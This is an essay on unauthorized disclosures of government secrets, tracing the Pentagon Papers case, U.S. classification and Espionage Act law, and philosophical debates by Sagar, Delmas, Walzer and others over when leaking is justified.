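# Unauthorized disclosure as a check on secret government programs

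## The Pentagon Papers and the law of government secrets

An unauthorized disclosure is the release of classified information, without official permission, to someone who has no clearance to receive it. Information is classified when the executive branch formally marks it as harmful to national security if released. Federal law treats most unauthorized disclosures as crimes, but they are common. Officials have made them for money, to win arguments inside the government, and because they believed the public ought to know what the government was doing. Philosophers, lawyers and officials have long disagreed about whether people who act from this last motive do right, and about what it means for a democracy to depend on them. Americans learned of the CIA's overseas prisons and the National Security Agency's (NSA's) bulk collection of telephone records, for example, from people who had no legal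 right to tell them.

The modern dispute dates from 1971, when newspapers published a secret history of the Vietnam War that a defense analyst had copied.

### The Pentagon Papers

Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, ordered the history in 1967. According to *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Kobrick, 2019), he doubted by then that the United States could win and hoped a record of the decisions would help later governments avoid similar mistakes. A Pentagon task force finished the work in 1969. It filled 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages, all Top Secret. The Defense Department made fifteen copies, and President Nixon did not know the history existed.

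The study compared internal decisions with what presidents had told the country. American forces had carried out clandestine raids on North Vietnam for months before Congress authorized a wider war with the Tonkin Gulf Resolution in August 1964. Officials had drafted that resolution before the supposed North Vietnamese attacks used to justify it. By September 1964 the Johnson administration had concluded that it would have to bomb the North, while Lyndon Johnson campaigned as the candidate of restraint. In April 1965 Johnson decided to use ground troops offensively and hid the change from the public.

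Daniel Ellsberg had worked on the study and was one of the few people to read all of it. In the autumn of 1969, while at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Pentagon, he began photocopying it with a former colleague, Anthony Russo. He preferred to go to Congress first rather than the press, because he thought this made prosecution less likely and that hearings would carry more weight than newspaper stories.

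Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, received the first batch that November and kept the papers for more than a year without using them. According to Ellsberg's *Pentagon Papers*, an extract from a later memoir, Fulbright held back partly because his aide, Norvil Jones, feared that if the senator released secret material on his own authority, the executive might stop sending any to the Senate. Fulbright also wondered whether the papers mattered: "Isn't it after all only history?" Senator George McGovern was keener. He agreed to read the study into the record during a filibuster, and showed Ellsberg the clause in the Constitution that protects senators from questioning about what they say on the floor. A week later he telephoned to say he couldn't do it. Ellsberg had also tried the executive branch, urging Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser,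 to read the study.

Most accounts say that Ellsberg then gave the papers to Neil Sheehan of *The New York Times* in March 1971. The Intercept's *How Neil Sheehan Really Got the Pentagon Papers* (2023), which draws on a 1971 legal memo and on interviews Ellsberg gave shortly before his death, reports instead that Sheehan promised not to copy the documents and then secretly copied them. It also reports that Sheehan already had about 1,000 pages from researchers at a Washington think tank, who had passed them on without telling Ellsberg, and that Ellsberg learned the *Times* was about to publish only the day before it did. Ellsberg never gave the *Times* the volumes on diplomacy, which he had shown to Fulbright, because he thought them too sensitive for a newspaper.

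The first article ran on June 13, 1971. The Justice Department sued the next day, and on June 15 a federal judge ordered the *Times* to stop. Ellsberg, by then in hiding, arranged for other papers to get copies, and *The Washington Post* began its own series on June 18. The newspapers had already revealed the secret when Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska finally used the constitutional protection that McGovern had pointed to. Ellsberg had also sent Gravel a copy, and he read from it at a late-night session, as POV's *In Context* recounts.

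### What the courts settled, and what they left open

Seventeen days after the first article, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). In an unsigned, three-paragraph opinion, the Court held that the Constitution puts a heavy burden on any government seeking a prior restraint, a court order that forbids publication in advance, and that the government had not met it. The justices agreed on little else and wrote nine separate opinions. Hugo Black and William Douglas thought that no court could ever issue such an order. William Brennan would have allowed one only on proof that publication would inevitably, directly and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea. Potter Stewart was convinced that the executive was right about some of the documents, but could not say that disclosing any of them would surely do "direct,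 immediate, and irreparable damage."

Byron White's opinion matters most to potential sources. White was confident that publication would do substantial damage to public interests, but he voted for the newspapers. He added that the government could still bring criminal charges after failing to get an injunction.

A grand jury in Los Angeles had indicted Ellsberg for theft and espionage in late June 1971, and later added Russo to the case. The trial opened in January 1973 and ended without a verdict because of the White House's conduct. A White House unit nicknamed the Plumbers had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. The FBI had recorded some of Ellsberg's conversations, and the government could no longer find the tapes or the logs. John Ehrlichman, a senior aide to Nixon, had met Judge Matthew Byrne during the trial to discuss making Byrne director of the FBI. On May 11, 1973,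 the 89th day of the trial, Byrne dismissed the charges and barred a retrial. He wrote that the charges raised serious issues that he "would certainly prefer to have litigated to completion."

The case settled only that the government could not stop publication, at least on evidence like this. No court decided whether it could imprison the source, because the charges were dismissed over the government's burglary and wiretapping. Nor did anyone with authority decide whether Ellsberg had done right. Later evidence about the harm favors Ellsberg. The National Security Archive (2011), a research group at George Washington University, compared the government's list of dangerous passages with the text and with the history of the war, and judged the claims "exceedingly thin even in 1971." The government still took forty years to release the complete study, about a third of it for the first time.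 But the harmlessness of a disclosure does not show that an official was entitled to make it, and White, who had read the government's secret brief, expected this one to do harm.

The Pentagon Papers are also an easier case than most that followed. As Douglas noted, the material was all history, none of it more recent than 1968. An official who exposes a program that is still running has a harder time judging what the exposure will damage.

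### Who decides what is secret

The president sets the rules on classification. Executive Order 13526, which Barack Obama issued in December 2009, lets the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials they designate classify information that meets two conditions. It must fall into a listed category, such as military plans, intelligence activities or foreign relations, and its unauthorized release must be reasonably likely to cause damage to national security that the official can identify or describe. Information is classified as "top secret" if the expected damage is exceptionally grave, "secret" if it is serious, and "confidential" if it is less than serious.

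Under this test, the official weighs the danger of release and ignores any benefit, which Wells (2017), in *Restoring the Balance Between Secrecy and Transparency*, calls one-sided balancing. For example, releasing a legal memorandum on why the government thinks a surveillance program is lawful might well tip off the program's targets, but the memorandum might also be the one document voters need to judge the program. Under the order, the risk is enough to classify it, and its value to voters does not count. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, points out that documents like this, which set out policy and legal authority, are commonly secret.

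Two clauses in the order offer limited help. One forbids officials to classify information in order to conceal lawbreaking or inefficiency or to prevent embarrassment, but an illegal program can still be classified if the official's purpose is to protect sensitive information. The other allows declassification in exceptional cases where the public interest in disclosure outweighs the need for protection, but the agency that holds the secret makes that decision.

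People outside the government can rarely force it to release classified records. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records, but it exempts properly classified ones, even those of great public importance. Judges almost always accept the government's word that the classification is proper. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that judges have upheld secrecy even for records they believed described unlawful conduct.

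Officials also classify far more than the order permits. J. William Leonard, who ran the office that supervises the system, testified in 2004 that half of all classified information was overclassified. Thomas Kean, chairman of the commission on the September 11 attacks, put the share at three quarters of the material he had reviewed. These figures are impressions rather than measurements, but they come from people who had seen much of the material, so a "secret" stamp is weak evidence that release would hurt anyone.

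The government also has discretion to release secrets. In July 2026 President Trump said that Bill Pulte, one of his appointees, could declassify "whatever" he wanted, and a former official warned that careless releases could expose cyber tools and get people killed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*).

### Clearances, agreements and the Espionage Act

An employee needs a clearance to see classified information. A 1994 statute, reproduced in Justia's *2012 US Code* (2012), requires a background investigation and a finding that access is "clearly consistent" with national security. The employee also signs a nondisclosure agreement, which binds for life. The government can enforce these agreements even when no secret gets out. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he had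 published without submitting it for review, although the government did not contend in the case that the book contained classified information.

An agreement of this kind cannot lawfully bar every complaint. A cleared employee may still report a concern through lawful channels, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee, though those committees were created in 1976 and 1977, after Ellsberg's disclosure. In August 2026 a watchdog found that the NSA's agreements did not comply with whistleblower law, and Wagner (2026) reported in *Watchdog* that the agency routinely failed to teach workers their rights. The Trump administration has meanwhile proposed nondisclosure agreements for the entire federal workforce, including employees who do not handle secrets. Two House Democrats introduced a bill in November to block funding for the plan, according to Wagner (2026) in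 *OPM's plan to make feds sign NDAs faces new challenge*.

The criminal law behind the agreements is mostly the Espionage Act of 1917. Prosecutors of press sources rely on sections 793(d) and 793(e), which carry up to ten years in prison. As Wells sets them out, the elements are these:

- The defendant had material relating to the national defense. Section 793(d) covers people who held it lawfully and 793(e) people who did not. Courts look to classification to decide what qualifies, and they also require that the government kept the material closely held.
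- The defendant passed it on willfully, which means intentionally and knowing that the law might forbid it.
- The recipient was not entitled to receive it. Reporters and ordinary citizens never are.
- The defendant had reason to believe that the information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Some courts drop this requirement where the defendant handed over documents, and a few seem to drop it altogether.

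Section 798 makes it a crime to disclose classified information about communications intelligence, the NSA's field, and has no "reason to believe" clause.

The prosecution need not prove that the defendant meant to harm the country, that the disclosure caused harm, or that a foreign government received anything. Nor is it a defense that the public gained more than it lost. In the leading case, *United States v. Morison* (1988), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Samuel Morison, who had given satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to a British defense magazine. The court accepted that he was not a spy but treated the act as a theft that raised no free-speech question. In the 2011 case of Stephen Kim, who had told a Fox News reporter about North Korea's nuclear program, the trial court held that people in positions of trust have no First Amendment right to disclose what they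 learn in those positions.

In *United States v. Rosen* (2006), a case against two lobbyists rather than officials, the judge set a higher standard, requiring proof that the defendants knew the information was potentially damaging. An appeals court later suggested that this standard was too demanding. Whether the statute applies to newspapers is even less certain. Douglas argued in 1971 that section 793 did not cover the press because Congress had left out the word "publishes", which it used in other sections of the Act. White disagreed. Wells noted in 2017 that the Supreme Court had never decided an Espionage Act case against either a source or a publisher.

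### Leaks, public whistleblowing, plants and spying

The statute draws few distinctions among the people who break it. The moral argument needs several, and everyday usage blurs them.

A leak is an unauthorized disclosure to the press by a source who stays anonymous. Intelligence officials exposed the CIA's secret prisons this way by describing them to *The Washington Post*. Public whistleblowing is an unauthorized disclosure to the public, meant to expose serious wrongdoing or something that citizens ought to decide for themselves. The standard example is Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who revealed the telephone-records program in 2013 and then gave his name. A disclosure can be both, because the first term describes how the source behaves and the second describes the purpose of the disclosure. The officials who described the prisons doubted that the prisons were lawful, so their leak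 was also public whistleblowing.

A plant is a disclosure that looks like a leak but has the unacknowledged approval of senior officials. Under Obama, anonymous officials gave reporters selected facts about drone strikes that made the program look careful, lawful and narrowly aimed. Meanwhile, the government argued in court that more openness about the strikes would gravely damage national security. A court sentenced Daniel Hale, a former intelligence analyst, to 45 months in prison for giving a reporter documents showing that many of those targeted by the same program were not terrorists.

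Section 794 of the Espionage Act covers spying, the delivery of secrets to a foreign power. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold Moscow the identities of American agents from 1985 until his arrest in 1994. Unlike Ames, who needed his disclosures to stay hidden from the public, Ellsberg wanted the public to learn of his. Defenders of officials like Ellsberg rely heavily on that difference, though an opponent can fairly reply that foreign intelligence services can also learn secrets from newspapers.

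### Sagar's dilemma of state secrecy

Stewart noticed but did not resolve a tension in his 1971 opinion. He wrote that an informed public may be the only effective restraint on the executive in defense and foreign affairs. But he then gave the executive the largely unshared duty of deciding what must stay secret, and therefore how much the public would know.

The political theorist Rahul Sagar made that tension the subject of a 2013 book, *Secrets and Leaks*. The argument goes as follows.

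1. A government must keep some secrets to protect the country. Sagar argues that the framers of the Constitution took this for granted.
2. An official who can hide a spy's name can also hide a crime or a blunder.
3. To tell the proper use from the abuse, someone has to see what is hidden.
4. The public cannot look, because showing the material to everyone ends the secret. Somebody must look on its behalf.
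5. Judges and legislators are the obvious candidates, but they depend on the executive for what they see and for help in understanding it. Legislators who receive secret briefings may not lawfully tell the public what they heard.
6. Giving a small group in Congress access to everything only moves the problem, since the public cannot see how that group behaves either.
7. An insider who discloses without permission needs no help from the executive, and so can expose what the overseers miss. But nobody elected the insider, or the reporter, to make that decision, and the insider breaks the law in making it.

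The checks with a proper mandate therefore work poorly, while unauthorized disclosure is effective but lacks such a mandate. Sagar still proposes conditions under which officials may disclose secrets.

The Pentagon Papers fit these steps closely. When McGovern backed out, Ellsberg's wife, Patricia, asked how he could be so sure that the senators were wrong and he was right. Ellsberg answered that he could not go by their judgment because "I'm the only one who's read these documents." His answer illustrates the third step. It also shows why the seventh is uncomfortable, because nobody could check the man best placed to judge. Norvil Jones's fear that the executive would cut off the Senate belongs to the fifth step.

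The Claremont Review of Books, in its review of Sagar, illustrates the courts' part in that step with a 1980 lawsuit. Morton Halperin, a former official who had helped run McNamara's study, asked the CIA to disclose the names of some private lawyers it had hired and what it paid them. The agency replied that a trained analyst could work out the size of a covert operation from its legal bill. The reviewer found this implausible, but the court deferred to the CIA, citing its own lack of expertise.

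The fifth step is an empirical claim and the one most open to attack. Manosevitz, in *Secrets and Leaks*, a review for the CIA's own journal, accepts it as realism about who controls the information. Aftergood (2014), a longtime campaigner against excessive secrecy, argues in a review also titled *Secrets and Leaks* that Sagar gives up on reform too early. Between 1996 and 2012, an appeals panel inside the executive branch completely overturned agencies' classification decisions in 27 percent of the cases it reviewed and partly overturned them in another 41 percent. Congress forced the release of millions of pages on the Kennedy assassination over the agencies' objections. In the 1990s, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary opened up decades of nuclear secrets without anyone breaking the law.

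These examples are evidence that the executive sometimes corrects itself, but they are weaker evidence against the dilemma because they involve subjects people already knew about. The public knew that Kennedy had been shot, and the appeals panel rules on documents that somebody has requested. People can't request documents about a program they have never heard of.

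## The case against officials disclosing secrets on their own judgment

Many critics of unauthorized disclosure agree that the government keeps secrets it should not. Geoffrey Stone, a law professor at the University of Chicago and a well-known civil libertarian, accepts that officials sometimes classify information to hide foolish or unlawful conduct, and that the public would sometimes gain from seeing it. He still called Edward Snowden a criminal who deserved serious punishment. His objection, in HuffPost's *Edward Snowden*, was about who decides: "Who gets to put the national security at risk?"

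### Authority

Elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide what is secret. An employee who gives a secret to a newspaper replaces their decision with a private one. Stone sees "no reason on earth" why one employee should have the power to overrule the people's elected representatives.

Boot (2018), in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, develops the objection by comparing disclosure with civil disobedience. Protesters who block a road leave the law they oppose in force, and the legislature can decide whether to keep it. A disclosure takes effect at once, so the official has in practice used someone else's power to declassify.

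Disclosure can also take choices away from the public. Sagar (2015), in *Against Moral Absolutism*, imagines Americans learning from Snowden that the NSA listens to German leaders, debating the practice, and deciding they approve. By then the Germans know too, and the eavesdropping has become harder or impossible.

The best reply is that in many cases there was no democratic decision to override. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who once headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, made this point in *Why Kinsley is Wrong About the Connection Between Democracy and the Publication* (2014). He was answering the journalist Michael Kinsley, who had written that the government, not the press, must have the final say over secrets. Goldsmith argues that voters cannot judge what they cannot see, and that a government with the final say could hide whatever it liked. Most legislators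 may know no more than the voters do. The political philosopher Michael Walzer adds in *Just and Unjust Leaks* (2018) that officials often choose secrecy because they fear that an operation would not survive public debate. Because the public doesn't know that the operation exists, it doesn't know that nobody asked for its approval.

Sagar answers that citizens can approve of secrecy in advance. *Critical Comments by Rahul Sagar on My Post on Kinsley* (Goldsmith, 2014) prints the objections he sent Goldsmith, along with Goldsmith's rejoinder. Sagar wrote that Americans surely want the president to keep the nuclear launch codes secret, so this secrecy has democratic approval. Goldsmith agreed that secrecy is often necessary but held that it always needs a special justification, because people "cannot govern what they do not know."

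The launch codes are a poor comparison for the disputed cases. The public knows that the United States has nuclear weapons and that the president can order their use, so voters can judge that policy without seeing the codes. Permission to hide the details of a known policy does not obviously include permission to hide the policy itself. Sagar's answer therefore works well for the name of a spy or the target of a wiretap, but much less well for a program voters had no reason to suspect.

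Sagar also holds that all three branches of government had approved the programs Snowden exposed. The political theorist William Scheuerman disputes this in *Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"* (2015). The government based its collection of telephone records on a section of the Patriot Act that, Scheuerman argues, Congress meant for obtaining existing business or library records in terrorism cases, not for building a vast database. If he is right, Congress had approved something narrower than what the NSA did. President Obama defended the programs, but he acknowledged in *Remarks on United States Signals Intelligence and Electronic Surveillance Programs* (2014) that after September 11 the government had too often taken on new powers without adequate public debate.

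Even where the reply shows that the insider overrode the executive rather than the electorate, it doesn't give the insider any authority. Goldsmith tries to supply that authority by arguing that Americans have in effect consented to leaks, since the government could do far more to punish journalists and the public has never demanded it. Sagar objects that the government rarely explains what a disclosure damaged, so the public has approved of leaks without knowing how much harm they did. This is a good objection, and Goldsmith makes a similar complaint about secret programs. Goldsmith's evidence also concerns journalists, whereas the government has prosecuted their sources.

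Even Sagar thinks an employee may be justified in exposing lawbreaking that the overseers have missed. But he calls the employee's warrant "tenuous" and concludes that the employee should disclose as little as possible.

### Delmas on political vigilantism

In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, the philosopher Candice Delmas (2015) tries to explain what is wrong with public whistleblowing even when it turns out to be justified. She rejects disloyalty as the explanation because people act from both good and bad motives, and a bad motive doesn't make an act impermissible. She also rejects harm, because careful editing can prevent much of it. Her own explanation starts from the idea of vigilantism.

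In John Locke's theory of the social contract, people who form a political society hand their natural right to punish wrongdoers to the government. A vigilante who hunts down burglars takes that right back. The legal scholar Youngjae Lee extended the idea to traitors and spies. Lee argues that a state can protect its people only if it controls the use of force, so citizens have a moral duty to respect the way power is divided between them and the state. A spy violates that duty by undermining the army or the intelligence services.

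Delmas thinks this comes close to describing public whistleblowing but mistakes its aim. Ellsberg wanted Americans to question what their leaders were doing with the army, not to weaken it. She therefore defines political vigilantism as crossing the boundaries around state secrets to challenge how the state allocates or uses its power, including its power to decide what is secret.

Whether it is wrong to violate a state's division of power depends on the state. Nobody has a duty to respect a tyranny's. After the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, the Chinese artist Ai Weiwei compiled and published the names of the children who had died, which the government had failed to do. Delmas counts this as political vigilantism, because recording the dead is a state's job, but she does not consider it even presumptively wrong. In a democracy, the people have settled the division of power together and have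 set up courts and legislatures to check the executive, so the duty to respect that division is strongest there.

Delmas holds that the duty can still be outweighed when a democratic government hides serious wrongdoing, or a policy that citizens ought to know about and debate, though she sets conditions on how the official must act. An opponent can reply that voters elected the government, not the official, to decide what citizens ought to know. Delmas answers that, by the same reasoning, no one should ever disobey a law, since every law is meant to settle the matter for the people under it, yet most people accept that some laws deserve disobedience.

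That answer defeats an absolute ban but does not refute Boot's comparison. Delmas denies that whistleblowers seize power for themselves, as a crime-fighting vigilante does. Boot thinks they do, since they decide which secrets are kept, and he seems right on this point. An official who publishes a secret puts other people at risk, while someone who refuses to obey an unjust law usually bears most of the risk personally.

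### Knowledge

An official might have good reason to challenge a decision and still be badly placed to judge the consequences. Walzer points out that the people who run secret operations have analysts and advisers to help them think about what could go wrong, and colleagues who watch them do it. A whistleblower usually decides alone, and the public cannot tell whether she is what Walzer calls "a good worrier."

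Boot cites Morton Seligman, an American naval officer who passed decoded Japanese messages to a journalist during the Second World War. The *Chicago Tribune* then reported that the U.S. Navy had details of Japan's battle plans. The article did not mention codebreaking, but a careful reader in Tokyo could have guessed it, and Japan would then almost certainly have changed its code. By luck, the Japanese never noticed. Sagar adds that a lack of visible harm is weak evidence that a disclosure was harmless, because the NSA doesn't want to announce which sources it has lost and terrorist groups don't admit to having been outwitted.

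Stone's own experience supports the argument. After the Snowden disclosures, he served on a White House panel that reviewed the NSA's surveillance. Budiansky (2016) reports in *Geoffrey Stone on Snowden* that Stone began by assuming the agency had "run amok" but decided, after working with its staff, that this was "completely wrong".

But Stone was praising the NSA for doing only what it had permission to do. Whether the public should have had a say in that permission is a separate question, which an official can answer without seeing every operation. How much an insider needs to know depends on the claim. Showing that a surveillance program does more harm than good would require knowing what plots it had uncovered, while a single document may be enough to show that officials have lied about its existence.

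People with all the relevant information also misjudge harm. Delmas cites the military tribunals at Guantánamo Bay, where the government long refused, on national security grounds, to let detainees see the evidence against them. A 2006 Supreme Court ruling forced the government to offer basic procedural protections, and she finds no sign that security suffered.

Taken strictly, the knowledge argument would also disqualify legislators and judges, who see only what the executive shows them. That would leave only the executive to judge its own secrets, which hardly anyone in this debate accepts. The argument is much more persuasive as a warning about particular material. Seligman knew the contents of the messages, but the danger came from what they revealed about the codebreakers. An official who doesn't know how the government obtained a document should be very reluctant to release it.

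### Promise

Snowden chose to work for the NSA, and Stone stresses that he accepted a position of trust on the clear condition that he would keep its secrets. Sagar contrasts such an employee with a conscript, who never agreed to serve. On this view, an employee should resign if the president's policies offend his conscience.

Boot gives two philosophical grounds for this. The first, from Immanuel Kant, is that if people broke their promises whenever it suited them, nobody would believe a promise and the practice would collapse. The second, from John Rawls, is that someone who benefits from other people's promises while breaking his own is a free rider. Some philosophers go further and treat the official's duty as what Joseph Raz called an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to weigh the case at all. A soldier, for example, is supposed to follow an order without first deciding whether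 it was the best one.

Ellsberg disputes that officials swear an oath of secrecy. In Common Dreams' *Secrecy Oaths and Edward Snowden* (2014), he wrote that he and Snowden had broken an employment agreement, and that the only oath either had taken was to support and defend the Constitution. He held that the agreement and the oath often conflict, and that he and Snowden had each chosen the oath. He is correct, and this answers the charge that Snowden broke an oath. But the agreement is also a promise, so the objection to breaking it remains. Appealing to the constitutional oath helps only an official who can show that the secret program violated the Constitution, not one who merely thought it unwise.

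Delmas replies more generally that the force of a promise depends on what was promised. A gangster who swears to his boss that he will kill a rival has no duty to do it. Boot accepts this but finds the comparison unfair, because promising to protect classified documents is not immoral. He is right that the promise is not immoral when the employee signs it, but she signs without knowing what the documents will contain. It would be strange if her promise bound her as strongly to hide the torture of a prisoner as to hide the date of an invasion. Walzer thinks that an employee who finds a clearly illegal or monstrously immoral operation should break the promise, and Sagar also rejects the idea that a pledge of secrecy settles the matter.

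Resignation is a weaker alternative than it sounds. An employee who resigns leaves the program but is still bound by the secrecy agreement, so the public learns nothing from the resignation.

### Generalization

Obama said in 2014 that the government could not keep people safe or conduct foreign policy if "any individual who objects to Government policy" could disclose secrets. He was asking what would happen if everyone with a clearance claimed the same freedom as Snowden.

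The columnist Walter Lippmann made a similar argument in 1954. Senator Joseph McCarthy, who was hunting for Communists in the Army, had confidential information from an informant inside the government and refused to name him. The lawyer advising the Senate subcommittee said McCarthy didn't have to. According to *Time*, Lippmann replied that this position freed officials to break the law whenever it seemed right "in their own private and secret opinion." Klaus Fuchs and the Rosenbergs, whom courts had convicted of passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, had acted on the same principle. People who admire Ellsberg and despise McCarthy's informant need something other than sincerity to distinguish them, because Fuchs was sincere.

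Boot also argues against a right to disclose secrets. A right to free speech protects foolish speech as well as wise speech, and a right to disclose secrets would likewise protect mistaken disclosures. He thinks the harm those disclosures could do rules out such a right, though he assumes that particular disclosures can be justified.

These arguments are very strong against the view that officials may disclose whatever their conscience tells them to. Walzer agrees that conscience is too private a basis for a decision that affects millions of people, although it may be good enough for refusing to fight. The arguments are weaker against a defense that rests on facts other people can check. Scheuerman points out that Snowden himself rejected personal conscience as sufficient justification and offered legal arguments that the programs were unlawful. Judges and citizens can assess those arguments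 whatever they think of Snowden, while a spy like Fuchs had no comparable arguments to offer.

Officials can misapply even a clear rule. McCarthy's informant could have said he was exposing serious wrongdoing, and might have believed it. Delmas says the risk from deluded whistleblowers is "next to null" if they meet her conditions, but a deluded official will probably think he has met them.

### Feaver's objections to Walzer

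Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, brought several of these arguments together in *Too Many Leaks* (Feaver, Stanger and Walzer, 2018), an exchange about Walzer's article. Walzer had separated leakers, who anonymously reveal embarrassing information, from whistleblowers, who report immoral or illegal conduct to their superiors or to the public. Feaver thinks the distinction should instead be between reporting to a superior and going to the public. He considers reporting to a superior a normal part of a healthy bureaucracy, but argues that going to the public breaks professional rules and often the law, whatever the motive, and makes the official "a law unto herself."

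Feaver compares unauthorized leaking to disobeying an order. American soldiers must refuse illegal orders, but military law makes no exception for orders they consider unwise or unethical. Soldiers should assume that an order is legal, and a soldier who refuses one should expect a court-martial, which ought to clear her if the order was illegal. In Feaver's view, Snowden could not justify his leaks on the grounds of illegality, because the executive had authorized the programs through its usual procedures and briefed Congress on them. Feaver also thinks Snowden released far more than a debate about Americans' privacy required.

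Feaver then likens leaking to speeding. Someone with a dying passenger should first try to get an ambulance, speed only if none can come, and accept the consequences. An official should likewise go to Congress before leaking. Feaver concedes that in rare cases a leaker "really does need to do the dirty deed", but he thinks most leakers serve themselves.

Walzer replied that armies teach soldiers the rules of engagement so that they can judge whether an order is legal, and that soldiers should assume a monstrously immoral order is also illegal. Feaver had blamed the spread of leaks partly on excessive classification and dysfunctional oversight, and Walzer observed that these conditions sometimes justify leaks as well as explain them.

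The comparison with a court-martial is also weak because a soldier can defend herself by proving that the order was illegal, while the Espionage Act gives an official no comparable defense. The courts may therefore never consider whether the public needed to know, even though Feaver wants them to vindicate the official on that question. His ambulance comparison is harder to dismiss, because an official who has not tried Congress, and has no good reason to think it useless, has skipped a step that might have solved the problem at much less risk.

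### Two invented cases

Suppose the CIA is sabotaging a hostile country's missile program. A statute permits it, government lawyers have approved it, and both intelligence committees have received full briefings and voted to fund it. Nobody has lied about it. An analyst becomes convinced that the sabotage will start a war and sends the file to a newspaper.

The case against an official who exposes a lawful covert operation because he thinks it risks war is very strong. Elected representatives who knew the facts made the decision. He hasn't seen the diplomatic messages that might show the risk to be small, and he could have resigned. His principle, that an official may expose a lawful policy he thinks dangerous, would equally justify a colleague in exposing secret peace talks to wreck them. He can reply that the voters never had a chance to object, but that is true of every covert operation,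 so the reply would justify exposing all of them.

Suppose a senior defense official testifies under oath, in an open hearing, that no American troops are fighting in a certain country. A supply officer knows this is false because she ships ammunition to two hundred American troops there every month. She tells a newspaper about the deployment but not where the troops are.

Respect for elected government counts partly in her favor. Congress asked a question in public and received a false answer, and its members will vote on the war without knowing that it exists. She can't say whether the mission is wise, but she doesn't need to. Her principle, that an official may correct false sworn testimony about a program, would not have justified Fuchs's disclosures, and anyone can check it against the transcript. Her promise to keep the deployment secret still weighs against her, but it is difficult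 to see how it could oblige her to help deceive Congress.

The answer is less clear if the witness corrected his testimony in a closed session the next day. Some elected representatives would know the truth and have chosen to leave the public record false, perhaps to protect the troops. The voters and most of Congress would still be deceived, but by disclosing the truth the officer would overrule people with a mandate to decide. In either case, Feaver could ask why she didn't first go to the committee that heard the testimony, since its members could have recalled the witness without revealing anything to the enemy.

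## The case that some disclosures are justified, and the tests for telling which

The supply officer who corrects false testimony has a stronger case than the analyst who exposes a lawful act of sabotage, but turning that difference into a general rule is hard. Several philosophers and political theorists have tried. Like the critics, they hold that publishing a secret needs a special justification, but they disagree about what counts as one.

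The duty to stop serious harm may justify some disclosures. Walzer compares an official who discovers an illegal and immoral operation to someone who comes upon a massacre. Anyone who can stop a massacre should do so, whatever the consequences for the killers, and the people running the operation are likewise not entitled to a colleague's silence.

The other is democratic. Delmas holds that a government damages its legitimacy, meaning its moral right to exercise power, when it hides what citizens need to know to judge it. A disclosure can help repair that damage, much as John Rawls thought civil disobedience could strengthen just institutions by drawing attention to injustice. Delmas agrees with officials that disclosures weaken public trust, but replies that trust is worth having only if the government deserves it.

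Both reasons apply when an agency secretly tortures prisoners. One may apply without the other when a secret policy is lawful and harms few people but many voters would reject it. The proposed tests disagree most about such policies.

### Abuse of authority

Sagar's test is the strictest. He thinks disclosure should remain illegal, because no official can be certain which disclosures will serve the public. In *Secrets and Leaks* he nevertheless holds that an official may be morally justified in breaking the law on five conditions:

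1. The disclosure reveals an abuse of public authority.
2. It rests on clear and convincing evidence, not hearsay.
3. It does not pose a disproportionate threat to public safety.
4. The official uses the least drastic means of exposing the abuse, and so releases as little as possible.
5. The official gives her name, so that the public can examine her motives.

In *Politics*, a profile for Princeton's alumni magazine, Noden (2016) calls the first three "threshold conditions" and mentions the other two separately. Reviews of the book in Lawfare and by the journalist Jack Shafer (*Live and Let Leak*) count all five.

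The conditions address the fact that nobody elected the source. She may expose only conduct that even the voters' representatives had no authority to engage in. She needs strong evidence because a fragment can mislead. Sagar told Noden that apparent wrongdoing may be "part of a very complicated game being played." And she must come forward so that people can see whether she was seeking an advantage for herself or her allies. Yale-NUS College's *Professor Rahul Sagar talks about his new book Secrets and Leaks* gives the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, an American-run prison in Iraq, as an example of what would qualify. But according to Shafer, Sagar wants newspapers to hold back when a leak reveals lawbreaking that is not a genuine abuse of power.

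Shafer finds the condition on public safety too vague to use. In 1979 a federal judge, Robert Warren, stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, predicting irreparable harm. Another publication then printed similar information, and the harm never came. If a judge who had heard the government's evidence could be wrong, an official working alone is unlikely to do better. But this is a poor reason to drop harm from the test, because an official who can't predict the damage has more reason to release very little, as Sagar requires.

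### What citizens ought to know

Walzer allows more disclosures. He thinks an official may be justified in exposing an operation that is clearly illegal or monstrously immoral, or one that citizens never had the chance to debate. His example of an undebated operation is American military activity in Niger, where soldiers died on a mission most Americans had never heard of. The enemy already knew about the mission because they were fighting the Americans there, whereas secrecy about the date of the D-Day landings kept the Germans from knowing it. To justify exposing an undebated operation, the official must have good reason to think that it does not legitimately need secrecy, and the disclosure must not endanger American personnel in the field. Walzer expects these limits to rule out many disclosures.

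Walzer also sets rules of conduct, which he takes from civil disobedience. The official must first do her best to persuade a superior, act openly under her own name, and choose recipients she can reasonably trust. He approves of newspapers whose publishers have long been committed to democratic government, but disapproves of WikiLeaks, the website to which Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave a huge collection of military and diplomatic records in 2010. He thinks even a justified source should probably be punished, though the sentence should be lighter the worse the government's conduct was.

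A source's fellow citizens decide whether she was right, and they can do so only afterwards. In one place Walzer writes as if they must agree both that they should have known about the operation and that they would have rejected it. Elsewhere he allows that a source might be right to open a debate and wrong about how it should end. The second view is better, because citizens who learn of a program, debate it and decide to keep it have still made a decision that officials had kept them from making. On either view, the source cannot know what citizens will decide when she has to act, and they may take decades to decide.

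Delmas gives the official more to go on. Her three conditions are:

- **Subject.** The government is hiding serious wrongdoing, or programs and policies that the public ought to know about and debate.
- **Act.** The official has tried lawful ways of making the information public, unless she has reason to think they would be useless.
- **Harm.** She takes serious precautions to limit the damage, including editing the material and choosing its recipients carefully.

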